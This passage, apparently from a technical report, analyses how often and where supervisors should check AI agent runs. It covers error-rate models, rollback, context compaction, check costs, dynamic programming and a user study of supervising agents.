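Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, repeating each length and planting errors in some of the runs. In practice, an experimenter could run an agent many times on a long task with milestones that a program can verify, for instance after 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps. A run would count as intact until it missed a milestone. The experimenter would estimate the hazard in each stretch from the runs still intact at its start, measure how the hazard changes within each task, and then average those changes across tasks.

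A higher failure rate late in a run could still mean that the later work is harder. If the order of subtasks doesn't matter, the experimenter could test this by placing the same subtask early in some runs and late in others. If the order does matter, a fresh agent could start at step 75 with correct files and a short summary. If it failed as often as the agent that had worked through the first 75 steps, the cause would be the work itself. If it failed less often, the cause would be the other agent's history, and the planted errors would show how much of that effect is self-conditioning.

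Studies need a separate control for differences between runs, since the runs that have not failed by step 75 may be the ones that chose a good plan at step 5. Restarting the agent several times from each saved state would show whether some states are much less likely to lead to failure than others.

The main obstacle is the number of runs required. If the hazard were 1% per step in the first 25 steps, 1.5% in the middle 50 and 2% in the last 25, only about 37% of runs would reach the last 25 steps without failing. Detecting the doubling between the first and last stretches with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take a little over 200 independent runs of the same 100-step task (again illustrative arithmetic). METR's newer release has about 24,000 runs, but they are spread over 228 tasks and more than 20 models, which leaves only a handful for each pair of task and model.

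## What a check resets: rollback, error history and context length

If an agent's history raises its error rate, the best schedule for checks depends on how much of that history each check removes. A full rollback after a check gives the agent a clean start. If the agent repairs the error but it stays in the context, the cause of the higher error rate remains.

### A model with two error rates

Suppose again that the next step goes wrong 1% of the time while the context contains no errors, and 5% of the time once it contains one. (These rates and the calculations based on them are illustrative.) The chance that a run is still clean before step n is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so the average error rate at step n is

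r(n) = 5% − 4% × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

Without checks, this average rises gradually to 3.5% at step 100, but each run's error rate jumps from 1% to 5% at its first error.

Suppose a supervisor checks the work every 20 steps and every check finds every error. About 82% of segments pass at the first attempt. After a failed check, a rollback returns the run to its last verified state and deletes the faulty segment from the files and the context. The next attempt and every later segment therefore start at a 1% error rate again. The 5% rate applies only to steps between an error and the next check, which the agent has to redo anyway, so it doesn't affect the best interval. Equal spacing remains best, as it does for a constant hazard.

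Large computing jobs have a similar problem, because a processor failure destroys all work since the last saved state. Robert and Vivien prove that saving at equal intervals is optimal if failure times are exponentially distributed. For other distributions, they use dynamic programming.

The result for agents depends on reliable checks. If each check misses half of the faulty segments, about 10% of the segments that pass contain an error. Later rollbacks don't remove it, because they return only to the last state that passed. If later checks look only at new work, the fifth segment starts with an average error rate of 2.4% instead of 1%, and equal spacing is no longer best.

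### Repaired errors that stay in the context

Instead of rolling back, a supervisor can tell the agent to correct its error. This fixes the files but leaves the mistake in the context. In the two-rate model, the average error rate then rises just as it would without checks. By the square-root rule, the interval between checks at step 100 should be about half as long as the first one.

A supervisor who remembers the results of earlier checks can do better than shorten the intervals gradually. The error rate stays at 1% until the first error, so the interval should stay the same until a check fails, then drop to about 45% of its original length.

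A fivefold increase is probably too pessimistic for strong models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to verify these before writing their own. Performance typically dropped by 10–20%. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one failed solution raised GPT-OSS-20B's error rate from 48% to 81%, but GPT-5's only from 12.5% to 18%. On two of the other three competition sets, GPT-5 did about as well as before. If an agent's step error rate rose in the same proportion as GPT-5's did on the AIME, its check interval should shrink by only 17%.

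Labelling the failed solution as wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were still closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. Rewriting or filtering the failed solutions helped, but accuracy didn't fully recover. These contexts didn't include a repair, however. An agent that has fixed its mistake also has the correct version in its context, and correct solutions in the context generally improved performance, so repaired errors may do less harm.

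### When length is the cause

*Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% from long contexts, in tests where all the relevant information was still present. For illustration, suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.025 percentage points with every step in the context.

A rollback also removes failed attempts from the context, but verified work stays. A segment that begins at step 81 therefore starts with an error rate of 3%, however often the agent has rolled back. The table compares the error rates at the start of each 20-step segment.

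| Cause of the rise | Response to the check | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 41 | Step 61 | Step 81 | Best intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors | Rollback deletes them | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | Equal |
| Earlier errors | Agent repairs them but still sees them | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.2% | Shrinking |
| Context length | Rollback after a failed check | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | Shrinking |
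| Context length | Fresh context after every check | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | Equal |

The second and third rows look almost the same, so a supervisor who knows only the average error rates can't tell whether earlier errors or context length is causing the rise. This matters because rollback removes the first cause but not the second. Comparing error rates at late steps in runs with and without earlier errors would help. If length is the only cause, the rates should be the same, provided the tasks are equally hard.

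### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system for this kind of rollback. It saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes it can't make further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about the failed attempt. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

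The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learns only which requirement it failed first. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was modest on tasks with short runs and much larger on the others. The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

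| What the agent gets back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Earlier context, earlier files and a note | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and a note, but the full recent context | 65.9% |
| Earlier context and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier context and a note, but the current files | 43.9% |
| Nothing (ordinary run) | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. When only the context is rolled back, the agent no longer remembers making changes that are still in its files. Without a note about its mistake, the agent may repeat it. The two-rate model leaves out this risk because it assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But if a misleading file caused the error, that file will still be there after the rollback.

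Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a similar pattern on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 67.89% of tasks without recovery, 69.37% with only rollback, 70.48% with only lessons from its failures, and 76.75% with both. A short account of the failure seems to help, even though AgentRewind did much worse when the full record stayed in the context.

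AgentRewind's large gain may partly reflect the benchmark, which its developers built themselves. Many of the benchmark's tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file. On the existing Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. These figures are success rates for whole tasks, so they don't show whether the step error rate returns to its initial level after a rollback.

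Rollback can undo only what the system controls. AgentRewind can restore workspace files, but it can't undo network requests or changes in external services. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may word a request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. They cite a study that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. An agent can't easily prevent this if its restored context contains no record of the first payment.

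### Replacing a long context

If a long context is raising the error rate, the agent needs a shorter one. The equivalent in maintenance is preventive replacement, which means replacing a part that still works because its failure rate has risen. In software it is "rejuvenation", which prevents failures caused by the ageing of a running program. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, combines rejuvenation with rollback, which corrects failures after they happen.

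Unlike a replacement part, which can do everything the old one did, a renewed context lacks whatever the summary left out. In the length example, about 10% of 100-step runs would finish without an error. A perfect renewal after step 50 would raise this to 20%. But if the renewal ruined 43% of the runs, only 11% would succeed, almost the same as without renewal.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how compaction, or summarising an agent's history, affects its success rate. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs, stopped a successful run partway through, and had one of 12 models compress the history to about 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, a loss of 43%, and in 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

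The effect of later compaction depended on where the agent kept its progress:

| Point in the run | Web search, from a summary | Coding, from a summary | Coding, from the files alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent's progress is mostly in its files, but a search agent's findings exist only in its context, so a summary of that context has to preserve more as the search goes on. When summaries left out information, agents often repeated work until they ran out of steps. Some summaries instead presented tentative findings as settled, and the agents stopped too early.

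The benchmark probably overstates how much renewal hurts performance. Each agent had only as many steps left as the original run had used from that point, so it could fail just by taking a longer route. The coding histories were also short, averaging 8,800 tokens for a complete run. The summary therefore had little long-context degradation to reduce, and the test could show hardly any of the benefits of renewal.

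*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, in which agents summarised the history whenever it reached a chosen limit between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, either context length had little effect on the error rate in this range, or losses from the summaries cancelled the benefit of renewing the context more often. With few tasks and two runs per setting, the study could also have missed a small effect.

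Summaries lost many of the agents' instructions even when scores stayed the same. On one benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the users' feature requests but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often work out a missing feature from its files, but not a missing prohibition. Copying the original instructions into every new context would prevent this loss with little overhead. The supervisor should also check the work against the original instructions, because the summary may have left out the rule that the agent broke.

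Better summaries reduce the damage from compaction. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the best summariser raised accuracy on a set of software tasks from 49.0% to 55.5%. Compaction can also bring a net gain when the context window is small for the amount of reasoning involved. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that, in this situation, its own compaction system solved 12 percentage points more of the long coding tasks.

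The timing of renewal matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a search agent that lost four verified facts because a scheduled summary came in the middle of its reasoning. If the agent instead waits until its context is full, outdated or wrong text may influence many steps before the summary. Summarizing right after a passed check is a sensible compromise, because the supervisor has just verified the work and can compare the summary with it.

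Giving each part of the task to a fresh sub-agent with its own context could avoid the need to summarise the main history. Salle and colleagues leave a comparison between sub-agents and compaction to future work. The last column of the *CompAct-Bench* table gives a rough idea of how sub-agents might do on coding tasks, because the agents in that column received only the task and the unfinished files, as a new agent would. Early in the run, they did about as well as agents with a summary, but later they did clearly worse.

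### Checks that cause wear

In most inspection models, a check does no harm. In *Optimal Inspection Schedules for Failure Detection* (*Operations Research*, 1979), each test increases the remaining failure rate but leaves the form of the lifetime distribution unchanged. For exponential lifetimes, the hazard is therefore constant between tests and jumps at each one. The paper gives algorithms for finding the best test times for exponential and uniform lifetimes, first over a single cycle and then for a component that is renewed.

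Under the single-cycle criterion, a test that shortens the system's life can appear to reduce losses. In the constant-rate example, where a check takes four steps of work, the expected loss until detection is 31 steps at a hazard of 1% but only 23 steps at 2%, because the failure comes sooner and the owner runs fewer checks before finding it. For the renewal case, the 1979 paper minimises the average loss per unit of time, which better suits a supervisor who wants the agent to finish its work.

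An agent's context can wear in a similar way if every check adds review comments to it. In the length example, a comment as long as 20 steps of the run raises the error rate of all later steps by 0.5 percentage points. With 100 steps left, this causes half an extra error on average. If each error wastes ten steps, the check uses nine steps in total instead of four. With only ten steps left, the total is 4.5. By the square-root rule, early intervals should then be about 50% longer than without this wear, and the last ones only about 6% longer. Checks therefore become denser late in the run relative to the beginning, but only because wear removes early checks. Shortening the comments or deleting them once the agent has acted on them would reduce the effect.

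A check may also damage work that was fine. *A Hazardous-Inspection Model* describes a device that enters a hidden impaired state before it fails, and inspecting a sound device may cause the impairment. Flage (2014), in *A delay time model with imperfect and failure-inducing inspections*, adds this possibility to the delay-time model, with safety valves in oil and gas production in mind.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable harm in agents. The researchers trained a small model to predict from an unfinished run whether it would fail. The model rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions reduced the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from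 64% to 38% but hardly affected GLM-4.7.

If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of these that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

change = pr − (1 − p)d

Intervention helps only if the failure rate without it, p, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing runs it rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful runs it breaks. For Qwen-3-8B on household tasks in a text-based world, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so p had to exceed 82%. The actual failure rate was 89%, which gives a predicted gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, intervention would lower the success rate by about 22 points. A check that only reads a copy of the work doesn't disrupt the run, so a supervisor can check often and still interrupt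 the agent rarely.

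## Computing check positions for an agent run

If checks find every error and each failed check leads to a rollback, the best interval between checks depends only on the work a check takes, c, measured in agent steps, and the step error rate, ε. The formula uses b = −ln(1 − ε), which is almost equal to ε for small rates, so an error rate of 1% gives a b of about 0.01.

### The cost of a segment under rollback

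Take a segment of k steps with a check at the end. (In this section k is the check interval and not the Weibull shape.) One attempt at the segment costs k + c. It passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ = e^(−bk). If attempts are independent, the agent needs e^(bk) of them on average, and the segment costs (k + c)e^(bk). Dividing by the k steps that count gives the cost per useful step:

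C(k) = (1 + c/k)e^(bk)

The derivative of ln C(k) is b − c/(k(k + c)). It is zero when k² + ck = c/b, so the best interval is

k = (−c + √(c² + 4c/b))/2

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao et al.) proves this result and shows that the best whole number of steps is always this k rounded up or down. For a check that takes four steps, the best interval is 18.1 steps at b = 0.01 and 8.2 steps at b = 0.04. The simpler rule √(c/b) gives intervals of 20 and 10 steps, which take 0.2% and 1.1% more steps overall.

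For small b, C(k) is about 1 + c/k + bk. The constant-rate model of hidden losses had bk/2 in place of bk, because an error there loses half a segment on average instead of a whole one. Its formula for the interval therefore contained a 2 and gave 28 steps for the same c and a 1% hazard. Using that interval under rollback would raise C(k) by about 3%.

Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison with the Young–Daly rule, which engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its state. That rule also contains the factor of 2, because a crash stops the computer immediately, whereas an agent with a hidden error keeps working until the next check.

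Rollback also limits the best interval between checks to at most 1/b steps, or 100 steps at b = 0.01, no matter how much work a check takes. At that length, 63% of attempts fail, and a longer segment would waste more work on failed attempts than it saved on checks.

### Tests with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Each task was a chain of 16 steps. At each step, the model multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. They estimated an error rate of 4.9% per step from one set of chains and fixed their predictions before running the others. They predicted that 44.8% of unchecked chains would end correctly, and 51 of 100 did.

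For the rollback tests, a program checked each segment and never made a mistake. The number of attempts per segment came close to the prediction:

| Check interval | Predicted attempts per segment | Measured attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 steps | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 steps | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The researchers then counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the fewest calls overall, as predicted. The 16-step result is weak evidence because, by the formula, intervals of 8 and 16 steps differ by less than 1% in overall calls when a check counts as 16.

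A second experiment compared rollback with unchecked runs, majority votes over repeated samples, checks of single steps, and a combination of step checks and rollback. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%, with each check counted as 0.874 calls. A decision rule calibrated on other chains selected rollback every four steps, close to the formula's interval of 3.8 steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest calls of those certified to meet the target. It used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as predicted, and one chain failed.

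These results are better evidence for the arithmetic of rollback than for its usefulness in ordinary agent work. The checking program could combine a segment's known constants into a single calculation, and few real tasks allow this shortcut. Error rates also differed sharply between states of the chain, so the assumption of identical steps was wrong even in these chains. Every chain used the same interval between checks throughout, so uneven spacing remains untested.

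The formula for equal intervals can still bound the expected cost when error rates vary. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the hazard always stays between a lower and an upper bound, the expected cost stays between the formula's values for those two bounds, even if errors are not independent. The result doesn't show where the checks should go.

### A 216-step run with a rising error rate

Suppose that a run has 216 steps, that a check costs four steps, and that b is 0.01 in the first third, 0.02 in the second and 0.04 in the last. (All calculations for this run are illustrative arithmetic, and whether real error rates rise like this is uncertain.) The best intervals are 18.1, 12.3 and 8.2 steps. Rounded to 18, 12 and 8, they divide each third of 72 steps evenly. The three thirds cost

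4 × 22 × e^0.18 + 6 × 16 × e^0.24 + 9 × 12 × e^0.32 = 105 + 122 + 149 = 376

step-equivalents. No other placement of checks could save even a tenth of a step, because the cost is already that close to the minimum of C(k) in every third.

| Schedule | Checks if nothing fails | Expected cost | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 18, then 12, then 8 steps | 19 | 376 | |
| Every 12 steps | 18 | 385 | +2.5% |
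| Every 18 steps | 12 | 412 | +10% |
| Every 6 steps | 36 | 415 | +10% |
| Every 8, then 12, then 18 steps | 19 | 420 | +12% |
| Every 36 steps | 6 | 617 | +64% |
| Every step | 216 | 1,106 | +194% |
| One check at the end | 1 | about 34,000 | about 90 times the cost |

A single check at the end is impractical because only 0.65% of attempts get through all 216 steps without an error. The agent would need 154 attempts on average, and a supervisor would give up or split the task long before that.

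Although the error rate quadruples during the run, spacing the checks unevenly takes only 2.4% less work than checking every 12 steps. The last third of the run accounts for about 6.4 of the 9.3 step-equivalents saved, and the first third for 2.9. The agent redoes 61 steps on average instead of 73, and the number of checks, including those on repeated segments, hardly changes. A uniform interval of 11 steps would take slightly less work than one of 12, at 384 step-equivalents.

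Getting the length of a uniform interval wrong does much more harm than keeping the interval uniform. A supervisor who measured the error rate early in the run and kept the 18-step interval throughout would lose about 10%, while one who guessed 36 steps would lose 64%. For most supervisors, then, estimating the average error rate well is more useful than finding out how it changes.

Uneven spacing saves more when b rises more steeply. If b were 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08 in successive thirds, a sixteenfold increase, intervals of 24, 12 and 6 steps would cost 411. The best uniform interval, 8 steps, would cost 444, so uneven spacing would save 7.5%. Keeping the 12-step interval would cost 475.

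If b doesn't rise but stays constant at 0.02, checking at intervals of 18, 12 and 8 steps leads to a 2.4% higher loss than checking every 12 steps. The supervisor therefore stands to lose about as much from uneven spacing as they could gain if b does rise.

### What a check costs

The time and money needed for a check vary far more than fourfold. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several ways of using language models to check model outputs. In the simplest, a model criticises and revises its own answer. Others use a larger model as the critic, take a majority over several answers, or let models debate before a judge decides. Compared with no check, a single check of one output raised the time by up to 28.9 times and the money by up to 53.2 times. The paper's introduction instead attaches these two figures to instruction-following and coding tasks. The models were small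 or old, with an 8-billion-parameter model doing the work and a 70-billion-parameter model as the larger critic, so the ratios may differ for current systems.

The table shows the rollback formula's results for a range of costs. The lowest is the measured price of a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra, and the highest is Sherlock's largest monetary overhead.

| Cost of a check (steps) | Best interval at b = 0.01 | at b = 0.02 | at b = 0.04 | Cost per useful step at b = 0.02 |
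|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.874 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 36 | 23 | 14 | 2.96 |
| 53 | 51 | 31 | 19 | 5.04 |

The interval between checks is about five times longer for the most resource-intensive check than for the least, whereas quadrupling the error rate shortens it only by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8. The interval is more sensitive to the error rate when checks use more resources, because it then approaches 1/b instead of √(c/b).

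Ro and colleagues found that some checking methods improved accuracy less than others that used fewer resources, and that some checks made answers worse. Their system therefore learns which method to use for each kind of task.

The formula treats c as fixed, but a reviewer who reads every step has more to read after a long segment. Zhao and colleagues show that if a check takes v plus η for each step in the segment, the same formula holds with c replaced by v/(1 + η). If a check takes the equivalent of four steps plus half a step per step reviewed, the intervals in the 216-step run would change from 18, 12 and 8 to about 15, 10 and 7. If c is entirely proportional to the length of the segment, longer segments don't reduce the total amount of checking, so the agent should check after every step.

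Checks may also take more effort as a run goes on, for instance if the reviewer has to compare each change with everything the agent has built. This weakens the case for checking more often late in the run. If the effort per check rose from 4 to 8 to 16 steps while the error rate quadrupled, the best intervals would be about 18, 16 and 14 steps.

A light check after every step can be combined with a thorough one at long intervals. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent errs on 5% of steps. The light check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The thorough check makes no mistakes and takes as much work as 2 steps for each segment. With the thorough check alone, the best interval is about 5 steps, and each useful step requires 1.81 steps of work. Adding the light check lengthens the best interval to 51 steps and reduces the work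 per useful step to 1.41. The light check removes nearly all errors immediately, so the thorough check rarely sends the agent back.

If time matters more than money, the agent can keep working while a check runs. Sherlock does this and rolls back only if the check fails. Compared with waiting for each check, this reduced the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks. A passed check then adds no time, so the time per useful step in the rollback formula falls from (1 + c/k)e^(bk) to (1 + c/k)e^(bk) − c/k. For c = 4, k = 18 and b = 0.01, it falls from 1.46 to 1.24. Every check still costs money, and when one fails, the agent also loses the steps it took while the check ran.

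### A dynamic programme for any sequence of error rates

In the 216-step run, the error rate changed exactly where a segment ended. For an arbitrary sequence of rates, a computer can find the best positions by working backwards from the end. Let B(i) be the sum of b over the first i steps, and let V(i) be the lowest expected cost of finishing a run that is verified up to step i. Then V(n) = 0 at the end of the run, and for earlier steps

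V(i) = min over j > i of [(j − i + c)e^(B(j) − B(i)) + V(j)]

The total cost from step i has two parts. The first is the cost of getting from step i to a passed check at step j, including all failed attempts. The second is the cost of everything after that check. For 216 steps, the computer compares 23,436 pairs of positions, which takes almost no time.

This version redoes the whole segment after a failed check, but a person who reviews an agent's work can often find the first wrong step and keep what came before. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a dynamic programme for this case in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, such as booking a trip and editing an image. Participants usually checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the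 agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

Suppose that the user has verified the run up to step i and will next look at it after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j)V(j) + Σₘ Q(i, m)[diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

P(i, j) is the chance that all steps from i + 1 to j are correct, and Q(i, m) is the chance that the first wrong step is m. V(i) is again the lowest value of T(i, j) over all possible j. If the segment is correct, the user spends time only on confirming it, and the run continues from j. If the first error is at m, the user inspects each step up to m and explains the correction, the agent repeats steps m to j, and the verified part of the run ends at m − 1. The success probability and times can differ for each step.

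The time it takes to explain a correction doesn't affect where the checks should go. The agent has to attempt each step from a correct state until it gets the step right, so the expected number of corrections, and the expected total time spent explaining them, are the same under every schedule.

Keeping the steps before the error brings back the factor of 2. On average the user diagnoses half a segment and the agent redoes the other half. If diagnosis takes d seconds per step, redoing takes r seconds per step and a confirmation takes c seconds, the best interval for small error rates is about

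k = √(2c/(b(r + d)))

If finding the error takes as long per step as redoing the work, the result is the same as for full rollback, so the supervisor might as well skip the diagnosis. The model for image editing used 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 for diagnosing a step and 10 for redoing one, with an error rate of 9%. With these values, the approximation gives an interval of about four steps, compared with about three for full rollback.

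The programme makes three strong assumptions: a user never misjudges a confirmation, every step after an error counts as wrong, and a corrected step is as likely to fail again as it was the first time. The first assumption did not hold for the eight participants, who missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a 16-step editing task in which the success rate was 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the rest. The programme placed checks closer together among the four unreliable steps in the middle. In another simulation, all steps were equally reliable, but the time for a confirmation rose from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 at the last, and the gaps between checks grew towards the end. The programme therefore concentrates checks where errors are likely and checks are quick, which may be anywhere in the run.

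Here too, the positions of the checks mattered less than their number. The researchers compared the programme with random schedules in which each step had the same chance of ending with a check. Very low and very high chances both wasted time. The programme's schedule took only slightly less time than the best random policy, which used the same number of checks.

### A study with 48 participants

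Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent in three kinds of task. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 or played a cooking game in 16. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the programme selected and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error at the same step.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. The average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because users had fewer new steps to consider. This suggests that human reviewers, too, take longer to check longer segments.

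Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. A late error leaves few steps to redo even if the user looks only at the end, so the earlier checks mostly added time.

The savings probably overstate what users would gain over many runs, because the comparison included only tasks with a planted error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed for their agent, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. The study also compared the programme with a single final check, so it doesn't show whether the computed positions are better than equal spacing. The researchers set the same accuracy for every step of a task, so they couldn't test rising error rates.

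### The final check and irreversible actions

Maintenance models usually let a system run indefinitely, but an agent's run ends with a result that someone will use. Both dynamic programmes therefore require a check after the last step, which makes other checks unnecessary in short runs. With full rollback and a check that takes as much work as four steps, the final check is enough for runs of up to 25 steps at b = 0.01 and up to 11 steps at b = 0.04. Each limit is about 1.4 times the best interval for that value of b. Near the end of a long run, another check before the final one isn't worthwhile if the remaining work is shorter than this limit, even at a high error rate.

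Experiments with Sherlock also support a compulsory final check. Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows of several linked model calls. Faults in the last call damaged the result most, because no later call could correct them. Faults in the first call came second, because a misunderstood instruction affected everything after it, and faults in between did the least damage. When money is short, the researchers therefore give priority to checking the last call, then the first, then the calls in between that combine the most inputs. This gave more accurate results than evenly spaced or random checks on the same budget. The experiment measured the damage from planted faults, so it doesn't show that errors are more common at the end.

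Some actions can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues mention an email sent to the wrong recipient, a permanently deleted file and the fees for changing a wrong flight. Their programme counts only time, but they suggest that future versions might require a check before such actions, however accurate the agent seems. The rollback formula also leaves out irreversible harm, because it assumes that redoing a segment repairs everything.

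An extra check is justified when the chance of a hidden error multiplied by the irreversible loss exceeds c. If g steps have passed since the last check, that chance is 1 − e^(−bg). For a loss equal to 100 steps of work and a check that takes four steps, the check is justified after five unchecked steps at b = 0.01 and after two at b = 0.04. For a loss of 1,000 steps, it is justified after one step at either rate. These thresholds are slightly too high because they ignore the work a check saves by finding errors sooner.

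The supervisor can often move an existing check instead of adding one. Suppose the agent in the 216-step run will send a payment at step 205. The schedule has checks after steps 200 and 208, so there is an 18% chance that something has gone wrong in steps 201 to 205 by the time the payment goes out. Moving the second check to step 205 raises the expected loss over the last 16 steps by only 1.2 step-equivalents, because the expected loss changes slowly near the best schedule. The check has to come after the agent proposes the payment but before the tool carries it out. The system should save a new checkpoint immediately after the payment, so that a later rollback can't erase the agent's record of it and cause a second payment.

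Many tasks end with an action of this kind, such as submitting a form, publishing a page or merging code, so the compulsory final check has to come just before that action.

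## Setting the next check from what the run has shown

A schedule fixed in advance sets the same check times for every run of a task. Two agents are both checked at step 40, even if one has passed every earlier check and the other has just repeated a failing command five times. Periodic maintenance has the same weakness. *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) points out that it ignores a machine's condition, so owners pay for unnecessary work on healthy machines, and random failures still occur. Condition-based maintenance, which dates from the early 1990s, uses measurements of the machine to decide when to do the work.

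Measurements can also set the time of the next inspection. In the periodic strategy that *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection* (2023) describes, railway track with degradation below the first maintenance threshold gets its next inspection within three months. The paper proposes waiting four or five months if the degradation is low. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) gives a general form of the rule:

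Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ + m(W(Tᵢ))

W(Tᵢ) is the condition of the system at inspection i, and the function m converts it into a waiting time.

For an agent, the supervisor updates the estimated step error rate after each signal, such as the result of a check or a repeated tool error, and sets the next interval from the new estimate. Unlike the wear of a railway track, an agent's error rate can't be measured directly, so the supervisor has to infer it.

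### Updating the error rate after a check

Take again the mixture in which a task is equally likely to have a constant step error rate of 1% or 10%, so that the expected rate before the run is 5.5%. (The calculations for this example are illustrative arithmetic.) After ten steps, the supervisor makes a check that finds every error. As before, 72% of the runs still intact at that point are on easy tasks, so a pass lowers the expected rate to 3.5%. A failure points to a hard task, because the chance of at least one error in ten steps is 65.1% on a hard task and only 9.6% on an easy one. By Bayes' rule,

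P(hard | fail) = 0.651/(0.651 + 0.096) = 87%

A failure therefore raises the expected error rate to 8.8%. By the square-root rule, the next interval should be about 1.6 times as long after a pass as after a failure. If a check takes four steps of work, the exact rollback formula from Zhao and colleagues gives intervals of about 5 steps after a failure and 9 after a pass, a slightly larger ratio. The calculation doesn't use the step number, so the same estimate and check result give the same interval at step 10 and at step 210.

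A pass on ten steps multiplies the odds that the task is hard by 0.39, and a failure multiplies them by 6.8, so two passes roughly cancel one failure. The order doesn't matter, because the results are evidence only about which kind of task the agent is working on.

Knowing a task's error rate from the start would save only a modest amount of work. With rollback and a four-step check, the best single interval for the mixture of easy and hard tasks is 6 steps, which takes an average of 2.45 steps of work per useful step. A supervisor who knew the error rate would check easy tasks every 18 steps and hard ones every 4 or 5, which would take 2.26, or 8% less. More than three quarters of this saving comes from checking easy tasks less often, and the rest from checking hard ones more often. A supervisor who has to learn the rate from the checks saves less.

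Checks that make mistakes are also less informative:

| Faulty segments the check rejects | Sound segments it rejects | Expected error rate after a pass | After a failure | Ratio of next intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1.0 |

The reviewer in the second row is lenient. Its rejections are almost as informative as those of a perfect check, but its approvals provide little information, so the supervisor shouldn't lengthen the interval much after a pass.

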